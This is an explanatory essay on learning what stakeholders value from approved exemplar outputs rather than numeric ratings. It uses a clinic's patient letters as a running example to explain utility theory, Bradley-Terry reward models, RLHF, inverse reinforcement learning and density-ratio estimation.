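# Learning what stakeholders value from exemplar outputs instead of numeric ratings

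## Utilities, ratings, comparisons and exemplars: the basic ideas

Learning from exemplars means training an AI system, or building an automatic judge of its outputs, from examples that people regard as good rather than from numeric ratings. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their users or the people they affect want. Most alignment methods need some signal of which outputs are better, usually ratings or comparisons. Many workplaces have neither, but they have years of finished, approved work.

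Suppose a clinic wants a language model to draft letters that explain test results to patients, and wants those letters to be good by its senior doctors' standards. The doctors have approved 300 such letters, but nobody scored them or kept the rejected drafts. The 300 letters are all the clinic can give an engineer.

The doctors are the stakeholders here, where a stakeholder is a person or group whose values a system's outputs are supposed to serve. Patients are stakeholders too, and may want something different from a letter, but one group is enough to begin with. The model in training is the policy, a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Here the prompt x is a patient's record with the new result, and the output y is a letter. The same policy, run a hundred times on the same record, may produce many different letters, some more often than others. A language model writes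 one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the probability of a whole text, π(y|x), as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

An evaluator is a learned function or model that scores outputs in the stakeholder's place. The clinic needs one, or something that does the same job, because no doctor will read every draft that a policy produces in training. The clinic wants to maximise how much the doctors value the letters, but no file contains that quantity. The engineer therefore has to optimise a surrogate objective, a stand-in that can be computed from the available data, such as the average score an evaluator gives to the policy's letters. Raising the surrogate does not guarantee that the doctors will value the letters more.

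The clinic needs to recover an unknown objective from data and then compute good decisions under it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) compares two research traditions that each focus on one of these steps. Structural economists focus on recovering the objective, and good decisions then follow more or less as a by-product. Control engineers typically take the objective as given and work on computing good behaviour under it.

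### Ordinal and cardinal utility

A utility is a function that gives a higher number to outputs a stakeholder values more. It matters for training whether the numbers only rank the outputs or also show how much more the stakeholder values one than another.

An ordinal utility represents only the order of someone's preferences. Suppose a doctor ranks three letters to the same patient, with P (curt) lowest, Q (adequate) next and R (excellent) highest. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent her ranking, and so do 0, 5 and 1000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that, for a finite set of options, an ordinal utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete (she can compare any two options) and transitive (if Q is at least as good as P, and R at least as good as Q, then R is at least as good as P). Completeness is the more doubtful condition,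 because a doctor may have no settled view on whether a warm letter with a vague next step is better than a cold letter with a precise one.

A ranking of letters is enough to pick the best one, but choosing between policies requires comparing averages, because each policy produces a spread of letters. In an example from the encyclopedia, one option gives outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 at even odds, and another gives 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first option looks better. But if the numbers are only ordinal, we can replace the 5 with a 10 because the order stays the same. The averages are then 3 and 5, and the second option looks better. Similarly, if one policy always writes a decent letter and another writes either the best letter or the worst, a ranking of the letters doesn't determine which policy the doctors should want.

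A cardinal utility makes the differences between numbers meaningful as well. The standard way to measure one uses lotteries. Offer the doctor a choice between letter Q for certain and a gamble that yields R with probability p and P otherwise, then adjust p until she has no preference. Say that happens at p = 3/4. Set u(P) = 0 and u(R) = 1, and the utility of Q has to equal the average utility of the gamble:

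u(Q) = 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1 = 3/4

If the engineer had set u(P) = 1 and u(R) = 5, u(Q) would have been 4. This second scale is the first multiplied by 4, plus 1. The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but on both scales the gap between P and Q is three times the gap between Q and R.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when this procedure is legitimate. Their theorem places four conditions on preferences over lotteries: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that whenever Q lies between P and R, some mixture of P and R is as good as Q. Independence requires that if R is at least as good as Q, it remains so when each is mixed with the same chance of any third outcome. A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function u such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher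 expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. Her preferences determine u up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, so any other such function has the form a·u + b, where a > 0.

Real people violate these conditions, especially independence. In the best-known case, due to the French economist Maurice Allais, many people choose $2,400 for certain over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so under independence anyone who chose the certain $2,400 should also prefer the 34% chance of $2,400, and no utility function fits both of the choices people actually make.

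There is also an older doubt about whether the numbers derived from lotteries measure anything when there is no risk. *Expected utility* (2002) recalls that Leonard Savage warned in 1954 against confusing von Neumann and Morgenstern's function with the earlier idea of utility in riskless situations, and that Kenneth Arrow had called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". This is a fair worry when a doctor is judging one finished letter. It matters less when she is choosing between policies, because a policy is a lottery over letters for each prompt. Her preference for one policy over another is therefore exactly the kind the theorem covers.

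Even when every condition holds, an option's utility has meaning only relative to other options' utilities. Preferences also do not show how one person's utilities compare with another's. Two doctors can have the same preferences, including over lotteries, while one thinks letter R is excellent and the other thinks it is only the least bad option. Adding their utilities together therefore requires an assumption about how their scales compare, and no amount of data about their preferences can justify it.

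### Three signals about the same two letters

The doctors' utility is not recorded anywhere, so the engineer has to infer it from indirect evidence. Two letters to a patient with raised blood sugar serve as an example. Letter A explains the result in plain words and gives the date of the next appointment. Letter B lists the laboratory values and asks the patient to ring the clinic.

| Signal | What the file holds | What is missing |
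|---|---|---|
| Scalar labels | A: 8 out of 10. B: 5 out of 10 | What a point is worth |
| Comparison | A is better than B | How much better, and whether either is good |
| Exemplar | A | Any score, and letter B altogether |

A scalar label is a single number that a person attaches to one output. People often give several such numbers at once. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) studies product ratings and peer review, where people score several criteria and also give an overall assessment. Ratings can't simply be read as a cardinal utility, because equal steps in a rating need not be equal steps in utility. If reviewers put special weight on very novel ideas, a paper that moves from 1 to 2 on novelty may gain less overall than one that moves from 3 to 4. Similarly, the doctor's ratings of 8 and 5 for the two letters differ by three points on the form, but we don't know how much the letters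 differ in the doctor's utility.

A comparison is an ordinal judgment that one of two outputs is better, without a measure of how much better. An exemplar is an output that a stakeholder wrote, chose or accepted as good, with no number attached. Zeng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. Their demonstration data (exemplars written by an expert) contain one reply, a polite apology with a new deadline. Their preference data pair the same reply with a worse one, advice to plead busyness and let the professor deal with it.

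Approval is also limited because all 300 letters passed, and the file doesn't record whether the doctors thought one letter was better than another. Exemplars still have practical advantages over ratings and comparisons, and they constrain a utility more than this description suggests.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is built around comparisons. Methods for exemplars reuse most of its parts.

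The first part is a model of how people compare. Write r(a) for the reward of output a, a number that plays the role of its utility. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that a person picks a over b:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), that turns any number z into a probability. Zero becomes one half, large positive numbers give values close to 1, and large negative numbers give values close to 0. Two outputs with equal rewards are therefore equally likely to be chosen, and the larger the gap in rewards, the more likely the person is to choose the better output. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that people judge rewards with some noise. Each time, the person perceives each output's reward plus a random error and picks the output that seems better. The sigmoid formula follows if the errors are independent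 and have a standard Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped.

A single comparison gives only the order of two outputs, but because people's choices are noisy, the frequency of repeated choices also indicates the distance between them. If doctors pick letter A over letter B three times out of four, the formula implies a reward gap of ln 3, about 1.1. If they pick A nine times out of ten, the gap is ln 9, about 2.2. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive distances from lotteries, whereas the Bradley-Terry model derives them from people's inconsistency and has to assume a shape for the errors. If every doctor picks A every time, the best-fitting gap is infinite whether A is hugely better or only slightly but obviously better, so the choices reveal little about the size of the true gap.

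The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. Zeng and colleagues note that the best-fitting reward is therefore not unique until someone fixes the reward of one reference output. The model also assumes that preferences are transitive, which can fail for a group even when it holds for every member. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three people and three answers. Each person ranks the answers consistently, but two people prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first, so no assignment of rewards can reproduce the group's preferences.

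The second part is the reward model, an evaluator fitted to the comparisons. It is usually a neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number. For each comparison in the data, training penalises the network by

−log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser))

The penalty is about 0.13 if the network scores the winner 2 points above the loser, and about 2.13 if it scores the loser 2 points above the winner. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average penalty.

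The reward model is meant to score letters that no doctor has read. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares this task with an election. A voting rule picks a winner from a fixed list of candidates, whereas a reward model also has to score outputs that no one has rated. The raters, whom the paper calls "evaluators", see only a small sample from an infinite range of prompts and outputs, so the network has to extrapolate to the rest. The raters may also not represent the wider population.

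Third comes the training of the policy. The engineer starts from an existing model, the reference, and adjusts a copy of it to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. To estimate it, we draw many letters from the policy, divide each letter's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two models give every letter the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours letters that the reference would rarely write. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model had some evidence, and β sets how strict the penalty is.

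This trade-off has an exact solution, at least on paper:

best policy(y|x) ∝ reference(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The best policy shifts the reference's probabilities towards outputs with high reward. Suppose the reference is equally likely to write letters A and B, and A's reward is higher by ln 3. With β = 1 the trained policy writes A three times as often as B, which happens to match how often the doctors preferred it. With β = 0.5 the ratio is 9 to 1, and with β = 0.1 it is about 59,000 to 1. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β, so somebody has to choose the scale that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves open. Computing the best policy exactly would mean summing over all possible letters, which nobody can do in practice, so training approximates it with samples.

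This method doesn't work at the clinic, because the reward model learns by pushing a winner's score above a loser's, and the clinic has no losers. The standard method does use exemplars, but only at an earlier stage, when engineers train the starting model to imitate them. The reward is learned afterwards from comparisons. Zeng and colleagues ask why exemplars aren't also used to learn the reward, given that reward learning can be formulated for demonstrations as well as for preferences. One difficulty is that a function that gives every possible letter ten out of ten, including curt and dangerous ones, agrees perfectly with 300 approved letters. To rule out such a function, an engineer needs something to contrast with the approved letters, and the clinic's data contain neither scores nor rejected letters.

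## Why stakeholders can supply exemplars more readily than scores

The clinic could still ask its doctors to go back and score the 300 letters out of ten. At two minutes a letter, this would take one doctor ten hours, which a hospital could probably find if the scores were worth having. Dewancker, McCourt and Ainsworth (2016), in *Interactive Preference Learning of Utility Functions for Multi-Objective Optimization*, doubted that they would be. They thought an engineer or manager would find it hard, and perhaps controversial, to put an absolute value on a system's results, and easier to pick the better of two. But they tested their method only on simulated utilities, so we need studies of people who gave scores to learn what real people find hard.

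### What a score out of ten leaves open

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how generated text is evaluated, reports that 82 of 147 studies used Likert scales, on which a person picks a point between, say, 1 for horrible and 5 for perfect. It also cites complaints that people find rating scales unintuitive and agree little when they use them. Another survey, *Text Generation* (2024), adds that raters often don't explain a rating or mark the passage at fault. If a doctor gives a letter a 2, they may have disliked its tone or spotted a wrong dose, and an engineer who trains a model on that score can't tell which.

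Raters also have no shared unit. Suppose two doctors score the same five letters. One gives them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the other gives them 6, 6.5, 7, 7.5 and 8. The doctors rank the letters identically and both average 7, but if the clinic sends only letters that score at least 8, it sends two using the first doctor's scores and one using the second's. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) makes the same point about diagnostic cut-offs, where two raters can disagree only because their scales differ.

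Experts can disagree on scores even when they share instructions. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) had specialists with at least five years' experience score about 300 product ideas generated by language models. All the specialists used the same rubric, a written guide to what each score means, for six criteria. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Among the experts in natural language processing, alpha was 0.48 for market size and 0.33 for innovativeness, but only 0.06 for how specific the idea was and −0.23 for whether anybody needed the product.

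Experts appeared to agree more when Hirota and colleagues checked only whether two experts put the same ideas in their own top halves. They divided the number of ideas that both experts favoured by the number that either favoured. Two people who each chose half the ideas at random would get about a third, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Still, a language model given an expert's own past scores usually predicted that expert better than one given other experts' scores, which suggests that each expert had a fairly steady standard. An archive of approved letters is also a coarse selection, which is a modest reason to trust it more than fine-grained scores.

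A rater's scale can also drift. A doctor who has just read twenty curt letters may give the next one an 8 when she would have given it a 6 that morning. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a related problem in language models used as judges. To give one overall score to a plan that affects several people, a model has to estimate how well the plan serves each person and weight those estimates. The implicit weights can change between calls, so the score can change even when the plan and the people are the same.

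Scores can still be useful. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) proves that even if each rater distorts the scale in an arbitrary and unknown way, some methods that use the scores beat every method that uses only the rankings implied by them. But the result applies to specially designed estimators, and the clinic still can't treat one doctor's 8 as equal to another's.

### How reviewers turn several criteria into one number

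Even a rater who uses the scale consistently has to combine several qualities into one score. Two doctors may agree that a letter is accurate but cold, yet one may give it an 8 and the other, who cares more about warmth, a 5. *Learning What Evaluators Value*, by Madeline Kitch and Nihar Shah, measures how much such differences matter by using hotel ratings and peer reviews to estimate the function that maps a person's criterion scores to their overall score.

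Researchers usually assume that this function is a weighted sum. Kitch and Shah assume only that it is isotonic, meaning that the overall score never falls when a criterion score rises. This allows for thresholds, and for criteria that matter more in combination. But such a flexible function can also fit noise when reviews are few, so their method minimises a sum of two terms:

average squared error on the reviews + λ · average squared distance from a weighted sum

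With λ = 0 the function can take any isotonic shape, and with an infinite λ it must be a weighted sum. The algorithm tries a range of values of λ on three quarters of the training data and keeps the one that best predicts the remaining quarter.

One test used 332,349 Tripadvisor hotel reviews from 2019, with star ratings for six criteria. The method's squared error in predicting the overall rating was 11.6% lower than that of a weighted sum. Most of the error is noise that no isotonic function of the criteria could remove, and after Kitch and Shah subtracted an estimate of that noise, the reduction was 69%. The function they found makes sense for hotels. With the other criteria at three stars, going from one star to two for service raised the overall rating a lot, while going from four to five barely changed it.

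Peer reviewers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, showed nearly the opposite pattern. In the 2026 round they scored each paper's presentation, soundness and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave an overall rating from 0 to 10 in steps of two. Kitch and Shah analysed 75,859 of these reviews and found that an extra point on one criterion added about 0.4 to the overall rating when the other criteria stood at 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they stood at 3 or 4. Contribution alone provided 47% of the criteria's predictive power. The algorithm selected λ = 0, and the pure weighted sum predicted worst of all the settings tested.

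The fitted function describes what reviewers do on average. Kitch and Shah used it to predict each overall rating from the reviewer's own criterion scores, then measured how far the actual rating was from the prediction. They call this gap commensuration bias, a term from the philosopher Carole Lee. The median gap was about 0.8 points, and one review in a hundred was off by more than 3. They then simulated a conference that accepts the papers with the highest average ratings, at ICLR's acceptance rate of 29%. Replacing the actual ratings with the predicted ones changed 16% of the decisions.

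I would not read the 16% as a rate of wrong decisions, and neither do Kitch and Shah. Area chairs, who make the real decisions, don't just average the ratings, and a reviewer may have noticed a flaw that none of the three criteria covers. Part of the gap comes from rounding. Reviewers can give only even numbers, while the function can predict 5.1, so a perfectly typical reviewer can still be off by a point. Many papers are also close to the acceptance threshold. In the same simulation, about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changed their rating by a single step.

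Some of the inconsistency remains even with a single rater. Kitch and Shah also studied reviews that two older language models wrote of ICLR 2024 papers. For a given set of criterion scores, Llama 3.1 70B's overall ratings varied almost as much as those from the whole pool of human reviewers (an error of 1.14, compared with 1.25), while GPT-4o's varied much less (0.32).

### Where exemplars come from

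Exemplars don't fully avoid these problems, since approving a letter also means combining its qualities into one verdict, and each doctor has her own standard. But exemplars come from ordinary work. A doctor who signs a letter may have to answer for it if the patient misreads it, whereas nothing happens if she gives an old letter a 7 instead of an 8.

People can also show some things more easily than they can describe them. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the example of early self-driving systems, which copied human drivers because good driving is hard to write down as a reward. They think the helpfulness of a language model's answers is similarly hard to quantify. In *ARCANE* (2025), an AI manager questions a stakeholder before work begins, and the stakeholder can answer with examples of the outcome she wants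 as well as with priorities and constraints.

How much an engineer can learn from an exemplar depends on how it was obtained. Suppose the engineer asks a doctor to write a few model letters. She will probably take care over them, and may do things she would never have thought to list, such as putting the reassurance before the numbers. But the letters are limited by her time and her writing ability, so if she writes badly, they will be poor examples of what she values.

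If she instead picks one letter from five drafts, her own writing ability no longer limits the quality of the exemplar. Her choice also gives the engineer four comparisons, provided that someone kept the other drafts. Without them, nobody can tell whether the chosen letter was excellent or just the least bad of the five.

Edited drafts are useful for a similar reason. When a junior doctor drafts a letter and a senior doctor corrects it, comparing the two versions shows what the senior doctor wanted to change. But she is more likely to fix a wrong date than to reorganise the whole letter, so her edits mostly reveal faults that are quick to repair. If the clinic's software overwrites the draft, only the final letter is left.

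The doctors approved all 300 of the clinic's own letters, but how useful those letters are as exemplars depends on how often the doctors reject a draft. An approval rules out only the worst twentieth of drafts if they approve 19 out of 20, but it rules out three quarters if they approve one in four. The file doesn't record the approval rate, so the engineer has to ask.

The weakest exemplars are those the stakeholder inherited. Some letters may predate the current doctors, or follow a template that everyone reuses because nobody ever objected to it. These letters may show only what the clinic was willing to send. One remedy is to show the current doctors a random sample of 30 letters and ask which ones they would still sign. This takes about an hour, lets the engineer judge how far to trust the rest, and may produce the clinic's first rejected letters.

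### When people can judge what they cannot produce

Many people can recognise good work that they couldn't do themselves. Most patients can say which of two letters they understood better, though few could have written either. Similarly, someone who can't steer a simulated robot through a backflip can still tell which of two attempts looked more like one, and this was an early argument for training AI systems on comparisons. If exemplars have to be the stakeholder's own work, most patients, the people the letters are for, can't supply them.

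Researchers who work on example-based control, which trains a system from examples of successful outcomes, reply that people can often find examples of success in tasks they can't do. A patient might bring in a letter from another hospital that she found clear. As in a comparison, she only has to recognise a good letter. I think this reply works whenever somebody has already done the task well. But if no hospital has ever explained a particular genetic test clearly, the patient has nothing to bring. She could still compare two poor attempts, and an engineer could use her answers to improve on both.

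Exemplars may also be scarce where they matter most. If 280 of the clinic's 300 letters report routine cholesterol results, only 20 cover everything else, including the frightening diagnoses where a bad letter does the most harm. A new service has no archive to draw exemplars from.

The letters reflect more than the doctors' values. Some are short because the doctor was rushed, and all of them may end with a paragraph that the hospital's lawyers require. A policy that imitates the letters will copy both the brevity and the legal paragraph. More letters from the same archive won't help, because they will share these features. Someone who knows the clinic can delete the legal paragraph, but nobody can easily reconstruct what the doctors would have written with another ten minutes.

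### Numbers that people can supply

In some settings, though, people can supply useful scores without much trouble.

In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon et al., 2026), OpenAI researchers asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge AI answers to contested questions, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each question, participants ranked four answers and then rated six criteria from −10 to 10. A criterion might be that the answer cites real pilot schemes. The sign showed whether an answer should meet the criterion or avoid it, and the size showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also add and rate their own criteria. After removing unusable entries such as "+1", the researchers had 986 questions and around 15,000 criteria.

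Hitzig and colleagues score a new answer by adding up the contributions of the criteria it meets. Each contribution is the criterion's average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion with sixteen raters counts twice as much as one with the same average and a single rater. They tested these scores on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 982 participants, 297 of whom were new to the project. Participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on 75% of pairs. The test was somewhat favourable to the scores, because for each prompt a model had rewritten one of the three answers to meet more of the criteria.

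A short version used up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt and weighted them equally. It matched the crowd's ranking on 76% of pairs. The participants' ratings helped to select those criteria, but the exact sizes of the ratings seem to have added very little after that.

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) obtained numbers from participants' choices instead of asking for numbers. The 26 participants, recruited from academic communities, compared hypothetical results of a system for allocating donor hearts. Each option listed six outcomes, including life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and the distance hearts travel. In one pair, option B had higher one-year survival on the waiting list than option A (67.4% versus 53.5%) but a lower transplant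 rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients (57.2% versus 62.6%). Participants chose an option or answered that it was too close to call.

The method assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the six outcomes, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. If a participant prefers option A to option B, the algorithm rules out every set of weights that gives B a higher total. It chooses questions that will narrow the possibilities quickly, and stops when the remaining sets of weights are all close to each other. This took about 40 questions on average, with a range from 17 to 74.

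On average, participants put a weight of 0.37 on life years gained, 0.28 on waiting-list survival and 0.04 on distance. The weights varied a lot between participants, with a standard deviation of 0.20 for survival. Each participant also answered ten further random questions. Their estimated weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80% excluding the questions they found too close to call. For the thirteen participants who had explained their choices in words, the weights predicted 82.3% of answers correctly, compared with at most 79.2% for language models that read the explanations.

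Zilberstein and colleagues then averaged the weights across participants, which assumes that their utilities are comparable, and trained an allocation policy on the result. In simulation, the policy achieved 95% of the value possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% under the current US rules. Value was measured using the same averaged weights, so these figures show only that a policy can optimise them well. The participants were also unusually patient, because the study excluded people who gave up, which they did after about eight questions.

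Numbers came fairly easily here because the problem was small. Six weights that add up to 1 leave five unknown numbers, and the same five apply to every option. The outcomes also have familiar units, such as years, percentages and miles. A letter, by contrast, has no complete list of the qualities that make it good, and those qualities may interact. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if we know only that improving an outcome never hurts, finding the best option for just two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. The weighted sum avoids this, but only by making an assumption that the ICLR reviewers would have violated.

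Naming the criteria mainly helps people say how much each one matters. Scoring how well an output meets a criterion can be as hard as scoring the whole output. The product experts had named criteria and a rubric, and often still disagreed. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), people who judged NeurIPS conference reviews disagreed at a rate of about 0.3 on the overall score and on every criterion. CoVal's scoring avoids this problem by asking only whether an answer meets a criterion, and the transplant study used outcomes that a hospital can count, which isn't possible for a quality like the warmth of a letter.

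One good attempt to get numbers for whole outputs is *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025), which asked five labelers how much of a fixed budget they would pay to replace one AI answer with a better one. The labelers priced over 25,000 pairs and reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. The amounts look sensible. They valued replacing a bare error message with a real explanation of data structures at 6.34, and a slightly fuller definition of "nuclear family" at 0.13.

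A reward learned from these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one learned from comparisons. This test is a little unfair, because only the first reward was learned from amounts of money. Training on the amounts also improved results on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, which is more convincing. But the labelers never paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum also divided each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation to make them comparable across labelers, which in effect assumes that everyone's preferences are about equally strong.

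The clinic could use this method, but each question needs two letters, and the clinic has kept only the approved ones. A model could write worse drafts and the doctors could say what each improvement is worth, but that would take more of their time, whereas the approved letters already exist. The table compares what each signal would require of the doctors and what the engineer would get.

| Signal | Effort | Skill needed | Information carried | Typical distortion |
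|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar label | Reading each letter and settling on a number | Keeping a steady scale in mind | Order, and a rough idea of distance | Differences in strictness, spread and weighting between raters |
| Comparison | Reading two letters per judgment, often for many pairs | Recognising the better letter | The order of one pair | Trivial and vital improvements count the same |
| Exemplar | Almost none for an archive, a lot for new letters | Writing a good letter, or recognising one | A complete letter that someone found good enough | Deadlines, house rules, the writer's ability and too many routine cases |

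## What a set of exemplars reveals about a utility, and what it leaves undetermined

An approved letter is evidence about a doctor's taste only when compared with the letters she could have sent instead. The archive doesn't contain those alternatives, so the engineer has to assume what they were, and much of what follows depends on that assumption.

### Exemplars as choices from an unrecorded set

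*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats nearly everything a person does to guide a robot as a choice, roughly the best available for the reward she has in mind. To interpret the choice, an engineer needs to know the options the person had and a grounding, a rule for turning each option into robot behaviour that a reward function can score.

In a comparison, the set contains only the two behaviours the person saw, while in a demonstration it contains every behaviour she could have demonstrated. When she corrects a robot by pushing its arm aside, she chooses one push from all those she could have given, and the grounding maps each push to the path the arm would then follow. Switching the robot off is also a choice, because she could have done nothing, so whatever the robot was about to do must have seemed worse to her than stopping. Likewise, a doctor who writes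 a letter chooses from all the letters she could have written, and one who picks from five drafts chooses from those five. An edit can be read as a choice among the changes she had time to make or, more simply, as a comparison between the draft and the corrected letter.

A choice is more informative when it is made from a larger set of options. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug. If a person picks between two routes that both reach the goal and chooses the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns about the rug but nothing about the goal. If she demonstrates a route herself, the robot also learns that she wants it to reach the goal, since she could have stopped anywhere. But nobody showed her the other routes, so an engineer has to guess which ones she was choosing from, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess may lead the engineer to infer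 a worse reward.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she didn't notice the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. In their simulations, a person guides a robot across a grid with patches of lava. Wrong assumptions about her options often did no harm, and the median loss was zero for all five kinds of error tested. In one case, though, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, so she demonstrated a long one through lava. The robot assumed she had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but didn't reach the goal, and it formed badly wrong beliefs about what she wanted. In the most extreme cases, the robot mistakes the person's choice for the worst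 option in the set and learns the opposite of her reward.

Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors can cancel out on average if the engineer is as likely to assume too few options as too many, and the person would make the same choice from either set. At the clinic, the engineer will probably assume too many. An engineer will tend to assume that a doctor could have written any letter, when she had only six minutes and a template, so her short letters will look like a preference for short letters.

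### Why imperfect choices reveal more than perfect ones

If the engineer assumes that the doctors always picked the best option, each approved letter y* gives the inequality r(y*) ≥ r(y) for every alternative y. A reward that gives every letter ten out of ten satisfies all of these inequalities. Doubling any solution or adding two solutions together gives another solution.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Inverse reinforcement learning means recovering a reward from behaviour, and they studied behaviour that is optimal over many steps. They found that a large set of rewards, including a constant one, makes the same behaviour optimal, which they called degeneracy. They suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats other behaviour by as much as possible. This rules out the constant reward,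 but it is only a convention for choosing between rewards that fit equally well, and the clinic has no evidence that its doctors thought the alternatives were much worse. Assuming perfect choice also has the odd consequence that if the doctors approved both a short letter and a detailed one for the same kind of result, the two must be exactly equally good.

Researchers therefore often assume that people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. The usual version is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of choosing y from a set of options is

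P(y) = exp(r(y)/b) / Σ exp(r(y′)/b)

where the sum runs over all the options y′ in the set, and b measures how noisy the choices are. When b is close to zero the person nearly always picks the best option, and when b is very large she picks almost at random. With b = 1, she chooses a letter about 2.7 times as often as one that is worth a point less. For two options and b = 1, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. Jeon and colleagues justify it as the most random distribution for a person whose choices come, on average, within some fixed margin of the best.

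Under this model mistakes are informative, as they were in repeated comparisons. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which rewards remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. An expert who always acts optimally reveals which actions are best and little else, whereas a Boltzmann expert also reveals how much better they are. The engineer would therefore learn less from a doctor who always chose the best option than from one who sometimes chose the second best. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same point about experts who always take the action with the highest expected value.

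However, the distances again depend on the assumed error distribution. Skalse and colleagues note that the distances could not be recovered under many other kinds of noise, and that real demonstrators are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

### From shares of letters to differences in utility

The plain Boltzmann model treats all options as equally available, which is unrealistic for letters. Some kinds are the clinic's habit and others hardly occur to anyone. The reference distribution, written ref(y|x), allows for this by describing the letters that would turn up for record x if nobody's preferences made a difference. The share of each letter among the exemplars is then

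p(y|x) = ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/b) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the shares add up to 1. This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the doctors in place of the policy and b in place of β. Zeng and colleagues derive it for human choices too, by assuming that people trade reward against the cost of departing from a default. The cost might reflect limited capacity to process information, or an aversion to ambiguity.

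To find the utility, take the logarithm of both sides and rearrange:

r(x, y) = b · log(p(y|x) / ref(y|x)) + c(x)

The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, which is how much more probable a letter is among the exemplars than under the reference distribution. The last term, c(x) = b · log Z(x), is the same for every letter about record x, so it cancels when the engineer subtracts the utility of one such letter from that of another.

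Suppose 20 approved letters report slightly raised cholesterol. Eight are short, seven are detailed and five are personal, meaning they address the patient's own worries. Each patient received only one letter, so the engineer has to pool similar records to calculate these shares. Suppose also that 50% of the drafts that reached the doctors were short, 30% detailed and 20% personal. The table gives the utilities, with the unknown constant set to zero, for this reference and for a uniform one, where all three types are equally common.

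| | Short | Detailed | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of exemplars | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Share of drafts | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Density ratio against the drafts | 0.80 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Utility, b = 1 | −0.22 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Utility, b = 2 | −0.45 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Density ratio against a uniform reference | 1.20 | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| Utility, b = 1 | 0.18 | 0.05 | −0.29 |
| Utility, b = 2 | 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.58 |

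When the drafts are the reference, personal letters rank first even though they are the rarest exemplars, because log(0.25/0.20) is 0.22, while the value for short letters, log(0.40/0.50), is −0.22. With the same 20 exemplars and a uniform reference, the order reverses and short letters rank first. Doubling b doubles every gap but doesn't change either order.

The drafts are the right reference here because the doctors chose from them. The density ratio is then the approval rate for one type of letter divided by the overall approval rate. If the doctors approved 60% of all drafts, they approved 48% of the short ones, 70% of the detailed ones and 75% of the personal ones. The uniform reference would be right only if the doctors had received the three types equally often. Hardly any two whole letters are identical, so engineers can't count shares of them in this way and often estimate the ratio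 with a classifier.

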